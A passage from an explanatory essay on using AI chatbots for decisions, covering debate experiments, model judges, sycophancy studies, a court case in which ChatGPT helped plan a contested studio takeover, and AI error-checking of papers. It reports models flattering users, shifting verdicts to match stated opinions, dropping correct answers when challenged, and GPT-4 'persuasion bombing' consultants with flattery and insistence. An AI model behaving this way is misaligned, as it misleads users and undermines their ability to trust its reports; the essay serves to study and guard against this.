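| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but final accuracy was only 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 participants, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so their true accuracy may have been no better than chance. They also started below 50%, so they could have improved just by guessing.

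The changes in people's answers are better evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 35% changed their answer after the debate, but only 11% of the 38 who were right did so. Guessing would not produce such a difference. In consultancy, 41% of those who were wrong switched, as did 44% of those who were right. People responded to the single model's arguments almost regardless of whether their first answer was right, much as they did in the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues. They also ended up more confident than the people who had read a debate.

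Participants' confidence was a better indicator of their accuracy after a debate. When Carro and colleagues combined these participants with those of another experiment, 61% of those who read a debate answered correctly. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74% did.

Combining several people's answers helped too. For the analysis only, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but never met, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Voting can improve accuracy because individual errors partly cancel out. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, this falls to about 35%.

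Group discussion did not have the same benefit in another experiment, in which 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A committee that reads two opposing briefs would therefore be wise to collect written votes before anyone speaks.

### How prior beliefs affect the result

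Few people have strong views on the questions about supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 because many people already had firm views about it. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debate sessions and one side in 448 consultancy sessions. It had access to reference sources, and participants could question it in both formats.

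| Share of correct judgments | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

People with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap was larger in the mainstream group because consultancy lowered that group's accuracy.

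Mainstream participants were especially vulnerable to a single model arguing for the wrong answer. When they were right at first and the consultant argued against them, they kept the right answer in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues did not establish why, but people who generally trust scientific sources may also be more willing to trust a chatbot that cites them.

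The two groups began with similar accuracy because a general attitude is a poor guide to particular claims. Someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. In the newer experiments, Carro and colleagues instead wrote the false statements to fit a false general belief. Of the 45 debate readers who held such a belief, 9 chose the right statement at first and 20 after the debate, a large improvement that still left more than half wrong.

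Rahman and colleagues probably found higher final accuracy partly because their participants were more accurate at the start. Their debaters also had sources to cite and had to answer the judge's questions, but no one has isolated the effect of these features. Most participants judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than the same number of independent sessions would. Participants' confidence was closer to their accuracy after debate than after consultancy, but they remained overconfident after both.

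### When equal space misleads

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for two briefs of equal length on whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies have settled that it does not, but the two briefs look equally substantial. Debate seems to have a built-in tendency toward what journalists call false balance, which is making a settled question look open by giving both sides equal space.

Both experiments offer some indirect evidence about the danger. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, four of the 38 people who were right at first gave up the true statement after reading a debate. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, mainstream participants switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. A false case therefore misled some people even when it was presented with a true one, but it misled more when it was presented alone. Neither experiment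 measured how divided participants thought experts were, so people could have given the right answer and still left with an exaggerated idea of the disagreement.

The best reply to the objection is that someone reading two opposing briefs doesn't have to start from even odds. If the parent initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the vaccine causes autism, a convincing brief for that claim should raise the estimate to only about 1.1%, using the same invented rates as before. False balance misleads people when they treat the existence of two briefs as a reason to start again from 50%.

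This reply helps only if the parent knows that the question is settled. Anyone unsure would do better to find out what specialists agree on before reading either brief, preferably from a source outside the chat, such as a public health body. The user can also ask for each side's evidence in proportion to its strength instead of at equal length. The model then decides how much space each side deserves, which gives it more influence over the result.

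Showing only the accepted answer also has a drawback. People who hold a false belief may think their own view is the settled one, and an opposing argument gives them a reason to reconsider. The problem hardly arises in the supplier decision, because no research has established which firm the manager should use.

### Letting the model choose the winner

A busy manager may ask a model which of two opposing briefs is stronger instead of reading them. This can work well on closed questions, though often because the model can already answer them without the briefs. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, the leading commercial models answered about 84% to 93% of questions correctly before seeing any arguments.

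Debate had mixed effects on the judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate adds little when a judge already has the relevant knowledge, and that small models may be unable to evaluate the arguments.

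Asking several copies of one model doesn't provide several independent opinions. In a further test, the researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with either a true or a false general belief and had them discuss each debate in groups of three. A copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, and a copy alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In groups made up of different models with different assigned personas, the pattern reversed. Models alone in holding the right answer gave it up 18.7% of the time, and those alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 25.8% of the time. The experiment can't show whether the models or the personas caused the change.

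Open-ended decisions are harder to study because there is no answer key to check the judge against. To work around this, Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 judging set-ups, based on large and small models, decided between them.

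Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so if a judge looked only at the merits of the cases, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured persuadability as the distance from an even split, |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is 0.25.

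Every judge favoured the stronger advocates, who won between 58% and 70% of the time across all pairs, depending on the judge. When the gap in skill was greatest, the better advocate won between 63% and 90% of the time. The large commercial models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also favoured the better advocate, choosing it in roughly 66% to 79% of these contests. All three date from late 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

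Some of this influence is legitimate, since a good judge should respond to a better legal point. Advocates won slightly more often when the researchers gave them a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that content mattered as well as style. But the judges may also have responded to features that people would not value. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but two law graduates who compared the arguments did not rank GPT-4o's lowest. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are not a firm standard either. The study did not test how far the same arguments would sway experienced judges.

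An effect of argument order is harder to justify, because order has nothing to do with the merits. Suttle and Lillis repeated the contests between their strongest and weakest advocates with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The verdict changed in 11% to 18% of cases for the large commercial models and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-nano was apparently close to guessing, although it had seemed one of the hardest models to persuade. A judge that ignores the quality of the arguments may therefore be either independent or unable to tell them apart.

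The manager can test a verdict by reversing the order of the two briefs, just as she could to check for the model's leaning. She should have one model write both briefs, so that neither side has a more skilled writer, and ask for each verdict in a new conversation. If the verdict changes with the order, she has no reason from this test to prefer either supplier. If the model favors staying both times, she can ask it which fact decided it, and checking that fact will tell her more than a third verdict would.

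## How the model responds to the user's own opinion

A model's verdict on a plan shouldn't depend on which brief it reads first or on what the manager hopes to hear. Suppose she tells a chatbot that she is keen to change supplier, and it replies that her plan is sound. The reply is useful only if the model would have criticised a bad plan despite her enthusiasm.

Bayes' rule shows how much weaker a model's approval can become as evidence once the model has seen the user's opinion. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of such plans are good, and that a model with no hint of her opinion approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Its approval raises the chance that her plan is good from 50% to about 73%. If the model approves 95% of good plans and 75% of bad ones once she shows her enthusiasm, its approval raises the chance to only 56%. An objection would then be stronger evidence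 than before, because the model made it despite its bias toward agreement. It would lower the chance to 17%, compared with 22% in the neutral case. An unwelcome answer from a chatbot therefore deserves particular attention.

### Sycophancy, politeness and good reasons to change an answer

Sycophancy is about what a reply claims, not how politely it is written. "You've clearly put a lot of work into this, but the quotation leaves out the moulds" is polite and still tells the manager about the problem. A curt reply can be sycophantic if it doesn't mention the problem because she seems keen.

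A model should also change its answer when the user gives it a good reason. If the manager adds that the new supplier has promised in writing to pay for the moulds, the objection no longer applies. But the objection should stay if she writes only that she isn't worried about the moulds, because nothing relevant has changed.

Some cases are less clear because the user's opinion can be evidence. A doctor who suspects a blood clot has usually examined the patient, so a model that reads only the radiology report has some reason to give weight to her view. How much weight should depend on what she is likely to know. GPT-4o evidently gave too much in the radiology test, where it sometimes agreed with whichever opinion the request attributed to the doctor.

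A simple measure follows from this. Keep the evidence the same, change only the opinion that the user expresses, and compare how often the model approves:

> effect of the user's opinion = P(approves | user in favour) − P(approves | user against)

If the opinion carries no information, the result should be close to zero.

### How training on ratings can produce sycophancy

Training on raters' choices can turn a mild human preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters who can't check the facts choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. Under the formula given earlier, the agreeable reply scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

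When developers train a language model towards higher scores, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.41/β), where 0.41 is the agreeable reply's score advantage and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time would agree about 98% of the time. Real training is messier, and raters also reward accuracy where they can recognise it, but a small bias in the ratings can still become a large bias in the model.

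In 2023 research for Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both human raters and the scoring models that imitate them sometimes scored an agreeable reply above an accurate one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

### Measuring the effect

After that episode, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford released a test of how often models flatter users, avoid criticism and reinforce false beliefs. All the models they tested showed high levels of "social sycophancy", according to EMARKETER's *Sycophant AI*. The result dates from 2025, and developers have since replaced those models. The idea behind the test still matters for open-ended advice, because a reply can flatter someone by avoiding criticism without stating anything false.

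In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni ask a model the same question in a neutral form and in a form that asserts a false answer with authority. Because the question is otherwise the same, they can attribute a fall in accuracy to the assertion. They also track the probability the model gives each answer, which can reveal an effect that a count of right answers would miss. For example, the probability of the right answer might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the model still answers correctly.

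Everyday requests can contain milder versions of the same pressure. If the manager asks "Is my plan to change supplier good?", she reveals that the plan is hers and encourages the model to say yes. She could avoid both by writing "Assess this manufacturer's plan to change supplier." Framing also affected GPT-4o's accuracy in the radiology test, but that test concerned a closed question and an older model, so it can't show how much rewording her request would help the manager.

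### When the user challenges an answer

People who doubt an answer often ask the model whether it is sure. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this on five models with 2,511 solvable math word problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. They challenged each answer in three separate ways, asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the model was sure of the specific answer, and asking "Shouldn't it be 36?" when 36 was never correct.

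The results for the problems with a solution were as follows. A range shows how much the figure varied with the challenge.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | over 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 95% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63–92% | up to 62% |

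When asked "Are you sure?", DeepSeek's model corrected most of its errors but also gave up many right answers. Out of 1,000 problems, it would get 950 right at first. After the question, it would keep about 538 of those and correct roughly two-thirds of the other 50, so its accuracy would fall from 95% to about 57%. If the same rates held on harder problems, asking would help only when fewer than about 60% of the first answers were right.

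Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much steadier, but the challenges still slightly lowered its accuracy. Each type of challenge turned between 40 and 50 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6 to 12 errors. The model had so few errors to correct that backing down from even a small share of its right answers outweighed the corrections. The scoring may exaggerate some of these losses, because the researchers took each answer from a marked box and a reply without one could count as wrong.

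The problems without a solution are closer to ordinary decisions, in which a user often leaves out something the model needs. The right response was to avoid giving a number, and the models did so only 18% to 45% of the time. Claude corrected 34% to 46% of its errors on these problems after a neutral challenge, but only 13% after a challenge that suggested an answer ("Shouldn't it be 36?"). About 70% of its wrong first answers did mention a problem with the question, though this estimate comes from a simple classifier that was right only 75% of the time. A user might therefore learn more by rereading the caveats in the first answer than by asking whether the model is sure.

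Results can vary greatly with the questions asked. The University of Arizona's *Study* reports that GPT-4o and three other older models corrected their errors every time they had a second chance, whereas in the mathematics experiment GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers.

A user who knows what is wrong with a reply can point out the error instead of only expressing doubt. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into good replies to 500 difficult requests. In one example, it removed a condition from a database command, so that the command would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged replies with and without feedback. The feedback either explained how to fix the error, only pointed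 it out, or stated only that the reply was wrong.

| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, especially the smaller one, Qwen3-8B. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with manual checks. A precise correction should help more than a bare "wrong", since it points to the error, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because these comparisons are only between feedback and no feedback.

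A model that always deferred would have done well in the inserted-error test, where the feedback was right, and failed in the mathematics experiment, where the suggested answer was always wrong. A user who challenges an answer usually doesn't know whether she is right, and she can't tell from the model's agreement.

### When the model defends its answer

A model can also respond to a challenge by arguing harder. Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work. The consultants were using the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

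They sorted the tactics into three categories from classical rhetoric. Appeals to credibility included apologising for an error while treating it as minor, showing calculations, and blaming the user for not supplying data. Appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original recommendation. Appeals to emotion included praising the consultant, imitating their phrasing, and often using "we".

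GPT-4's replies became more insistent as consultants kept questioning them. It first added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised to be more transparent, but recommended the same thing. After further questions, it used a wider mix of these appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large amounts of unrequested data and analysis that could lead users to override their own expert judgement.

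A reply can evidently be both flattering and stubborn. The consultant gains nothing from an apparent concession such as "You are correct in your assessment" if the recommendation and the reasons for it are unchanged.

The study can't establish that challenging a model makes its advice worse. The consultants chose what to ask, and those who pressed hardest may have received the weakest answers. Asking for a justification should also produce more reasons, even when the recommendation is correct. The logs record what GPT-4 wrote, but measuring how its replies influenced the consultants would require a comparison with others who received plainer ones. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the business case had a correct answer and objects that the researchers used GPT-4, a model from 2023.

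Accounts of the study's size also differ. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants instead of 72. The larger figure may include people who never tried to check the output.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on a newer model. The mathematics experiment offers limited evidence that the underlying problem persisted after GPT-4, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 57% to 59% of its wrong answers to solvable problems when challenged. But keeping a wrong answer is different from trying to persuade the user that it is right, and Lachenmaier and colleagues did not study rhetoric.

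### How a chief executive used ChatGPT to plan a takeover

A Delaware court case shows how a user's goal can shape a model's advice even when the model's first answer is unwelcome to the user. In 2021, the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so revenue of about $150 million would trigger the full payment. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of its operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only on narrow grounds such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

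In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover", Vice Chancellor Lori Will recounts in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026). He began to consider dismissing the three executives.

Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, had already told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape and that this could matter in a lawsuit. On 2 June, she warned that Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed the executives for cause and the game met its sales goal. She added that dismissing them would expose the company to "lawsuit and reputation risk". Kim then consulted ChatGPT.

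Kim's exact question is unknown because he deleted the chat, as he admitted at trial. But he complained in a message to Park that ChatGPT had begun to describe the earnout as hard to cancel, which was much the same conclusion his human adviser had reached. Kim clearly hoped for a different answer, and that gave him even more reason to take this one seriously.

But he then took the goal for granted. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked how to proceed if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". It advised Krafton to tell fans that the dispute was about protecting quality, lock down the studio's publishing rights and access to its code, and prepare material for a legal defence. It also recommended retention packages for staff and a combination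 of pressure and incentives.

Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It took control of the studio's account on Steam, the online shop where the studio would have released the game. It also falsely told fans in a post that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the project. On 1 July, it dismissed both founders and Gill. Its stated reason was that they intended to release the game too early.

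This could happen without ChatGPT flattering Kim. The model could answer no if he asked whether Krafton could avoid the payment, but when he asked what to do if talks failed, answering the question meant giving him a plan. The plan did include seeking outside consultation and preparing memoranda on the contract. The summary Will quotes contains no warning that locking the studio out might itself breach the contract, but she quotes only part of the exchange.

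Kim was exploring dismissals before he consulted ChatGPT, and a colleague encouraged him too. On 27 June Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, suggested that it might be easier to "just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton might have done much the same thing without ChatGPT.

On 16 March 2026, Will held that Krafton had breached the contract by dismissing the executives without valid cause and taking control of the studio. She reinstated Gill and extended the earnout period by 258 days, leaving any damages for a later phase. The ChatGPT conversations were evidence of what Krafton was trying to do, but using a chatbot was not itself the breach. In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger note that the opinion sets no new legal standard for AI use, but warn that the law may not protect such conversations from disclosure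 in court.

Some accounts of the ruling go beyond the opinion. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge ordered Krafton to reverse everything it had done, but Will declined to return the founders to their jobs or restore the three executives to the studio's board. Fortune also described the plan as a way to avoid a $250 million payout, but that was the maximum payout, not the forecast. Will wrote that Kim "consulted an artificial intelligence chatbot to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy". Dhanawade and colleagues attribute the warning about dismissals to Krafton's legal team, whereas the opinion attributes it to Park.

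The parties settled in July 2026 and Gill left the studio again, according to *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (Holt, 2026).

### Keeping one's own opinion out of the answer

The simplest remedy is to leave out the preferred answer while still giving the model the facts:

| Request that reveals the goal | More neutral request |
|---|---|
| Is my plan to change supplier good? | Using these documents, assess whether this manufacturer should change supplier or stay |
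| How can we avoid paying the earnout? | If the buyer dismisses the studio's managers, does this contract still require it to pay the earnout? |

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect, because experiments such as the radiology test used closed questions. Hiding an opinion may fail if the documents reveal it, for example through a file named "Reasons to switch". Presenting the plan as someone else's can introduce a new bias. For example, writing "My colleague wants to change supplier, but I have doubts" may make the model judge the plan too harshly.

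The manager can test for this by sending the same documents in two separate conversations, saying in one that she favours the change and in the other that she opposes it. If the verdict matches her stated opinion both times, she should disregard the verdict and look at the facts in each reply. If the verdict stays the same, her opinion probably isn't determining it, although the model could still be wrong for another reason.

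When a user and the model already disagree, starting a new conversation may help. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tries to explain why, in earlier research, models identified the better of two answers more reliably when given both together than when a user presented one as a rebuttal. The paper supports pasting both positions into a new chat without saying whose they are, which also removes the earlier apologies and arguments. However, the same model may repeat its mistake.

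Walsh passes on other advice from the consultancy study, including checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic replies. These are sensible precautions, but the article doesn't report any tests of them.

A model can respond to "Are you sure?" by keeping or abandoning its conclusion, and the mathematics experiment shows that either response can be a mistake. To get something they can investigate, users could instead ask, "What fact would make this recommendation wrong, and where could I check it?" None of the experiments described here tested that wording, so the case for it depends on how useful the check is.

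Suppose the model recommends leaving the current supplier because of its late deliveries, then replies to this question that the manager's own firm may have ordered too late. If the order dates confirm this, she should tell the model and include the dates, since specific information is more useful to it than a complaint. She should then check whether the new reply changes the recommendation or contains only an apology.

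## Using a model to find errors in reasoning and documents

Before sending her board a two-page memo recommending the new supplier, the manager pastes it into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with it. She could do the same with the supplier's brochure or a report written by another model. Her own memo is the easiest to check, because she knows what she meant and where each figure came from. She would have to ask the supplier what the brochure meant and where its figures came from, and the other model's report may contain mistakes that the chatbot would make too.

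### Four kinds of error

Errors differ in what it takes to confirm them. Her memo might contain one of each kind:

| Kind of error | In the memo | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The current contract ends in March, when it really ends in June | Read the contract |
| Invalid step | The price falls from €4.20 to €3.70, "so we save 14%" | Redo the sum: €0.50 ÷ €4.20 is about 12% |
| Missing consideration | Nothing about the cost of new moulds | Ask the new supplier who pays for them |
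| Bad assumption | The firm will keep buying 60,000 housings a year | Look at the order book, and work out how far orders could fall before the change stops paying |

She can settle the first two with a document and a calculator. Checking the memo line by line won't reveal the missing cost of the moulds. Nobody can confirm next year's orders, but she can work out how many are needed to break even. If the moulds cost €15,000, a saving of €0.50 per housing covers that after 30,000 housings. Orders could therefore fall by almost half before the change lost money in its first year.

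In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to find examples of the first two kinds in published AI research. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, about 100 times the true figure. Another contained a proof that wrongly assumed a property of two matrices (grids of numbers) must carry over to their product, which a single counterexample is enough to disprove.

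### A procedure for criticising a document

If she asks only whether the memo contains errors, the answer will probably be yes, however good the memo is. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. A manual check of 30 articles found that some of the flagged errors were not errors and others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausible and more serious, and those were too complex to confirm.

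A more useful procedure has three steps:

1. Split the text into claims. Ask the model to quote each statement that the conclusion depends on, and add any that it missed.
2. Request the strongest objection to each claim, with the passage quoted, its location and a way to check the objection. Allow "no objection" as an answer. Ask separately what the document leaves out.
3. Verify each objection outside the chat, for example by opening the contract or calling the supplier. Asking the same chat to confirm it may only produce a more forceful defence, as the consultants who questioned GPT-4 found.

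In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for the first step. They planted errors in papers from eight fields and compared two ways of having GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, read the papers. The model found 59.8% of the errors when it read each paper in one pass, and 71.6% when a program gave it one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper so far. The summary matters because some errors are contradictions between distant pages. For the same reason, the manager should keep the whole memo in the chat while the model examines each claim.

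Detailed instructions also help. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave the papers to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs and fetch documents. The agent found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given long instructions on what to check. With the long instructions, it wrote programs to test the numbers, whereas with the short request it only read the paper and replied.

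Asking the model where each error is makes false objections easier to dismiss. Some of the false alarms that Bianchi and colleagues describe came from misreading the file. In one case, the software that converted a paper to text dropped a square root sign, and the checker then reported a mistake in the formula. Someone who knows which formula to check can see the sign on the original page in seconds.

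### What models find in scientific papers

Scientific papers are a good test because experts can confirm many of the errors in them. Researchers report recall, the share of errors that the checker finds, and precision, the share of its flags that point to real errors.

Two of the strongest systems in the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues were GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions and Skepthical, which the researchers built. Skepthical combines models from three companies, reads the cited papers and runs calculations.

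| Share of planted errors found | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 18.2% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| Wrong numbers | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Wrong mathematics | 75.6% | 73.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| General issues, such as contradictions | 72.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
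| All | 61.3% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

Both systems were much better at finding errors that a reader could detect from the paper alone than at noticing where it misreported someone else's work. Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures may already be too low.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered copies of the papers were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These judgments came from language models and automatic checks, so they are less certain than an expert's.

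Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flags that their own tool had raised in 60 published papers and agreed with 263, a precision of 83.2%. They had chosen papers in which the tool had already flagged something potentially serious. The tool's recall was lower, as it found 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in other papers.

Planted errors may differ from those that people make naturally. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 29 real errors from mathematics and computer science papers that had later needed a correction or retraction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single request. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. The test didn't count how many sound passages the tool also criticised.

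Google also offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before two conferences. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors responded to surveys about it, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Of the respondents, 11.6% in theoretical computer science and 35.4% in machine learning said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix. But only 55.8% and 64.8%, respectively, found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

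Models are still weak at noticing omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, partly by deleting important sentences. The best system he tested found 71. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One of these removed a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A careful reviewer might have noticed its absence and asked whether they had left out unfavourable results.

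### The HAWK result

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model found a better way to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would remain secure against quantum computers, and it had already survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

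Several copies of the model, with occasional guidance from one researcher, read the literature, ran experiments and eventually found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had not shown whether anyone could find one. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

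The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, but the model had also written a program that carried out the full attack, so people could test the result without trusting the model's reasoning. The HAWK team helped verify it, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the team then withdrew the scheme.

The result shows that a model can find a serious error that specialists have missed, but not how often this happens, because Anthropic chose to publish its strongest attacks.

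### Errors found and errors invented

A critic can find more errors by objecting to more things, but then more of its objections will be wrong. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues measured this trade-off at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to criticise code, and paid programmers to insert subtle bugs for it to find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than the programmers hired to review the code, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

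CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters more often than the programmers did. The researchers could adjust this balance. Their method produced many candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of:

> quality score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that listed more real bugs, but also more false or trivial ones. The researchers did not know which bonus size would help reviewers most. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's list instead of starting from scratch caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

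Models several generations newer than CriticGPT still have this problem. In Litvak's test, the systems that found more of the planted errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5's best run produced 512 comments on 10 papers and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody checked the other comments, some of which may have identified real flaws in the original papers. Users of a public version of the passage-by-passage system complained to Nguyen and colleagues mostly about false alarms and trivial objections.

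False alarms become a serious burden when most of a document is sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long report makes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A checker finds 90% of the errors, which is 18. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 sound claims, which is 98. The reader receives 116 flags, and only 18 are real:

> precision = 18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5%

If each flag takes 10 minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 19 hours, including about 16 hours on false alarms. That is still far less than the 167 hours needed to check all 1,000 claims. But the reader must check the last flag as carefully as the first, even after finding that most of the others were false alarms. If she wrongly dismisses a third of the flags that mark real errors, she catches 12 of the 20 errors.

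In this example, reducing false alarms would help her more than improving detection. A checker that found all 20 errors would raise 118 flags, and 17% of them would mark real errors. One that still found 18 but flagged only 1% of sound claims would raise about 28 flags, and 64% of them would mark real errors.

The share of flags that are real also depends on how many errors the document contains. If the report had 200 errors instead of 20, the original checker would raise 260 flags, and 180 would be real. A flag from the same checker is therefore more likely to be false when the document was written carefully.

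In published work, "false-positive rate" can mean either the share of sound claims that a checker flags or the share of its flags that are wrong. For the invented checker in the example, the first is 10% and the second is 84%. Zubeldia and colleagues report the second, so their rates of under 10% are much better than the invented checker's 84%.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

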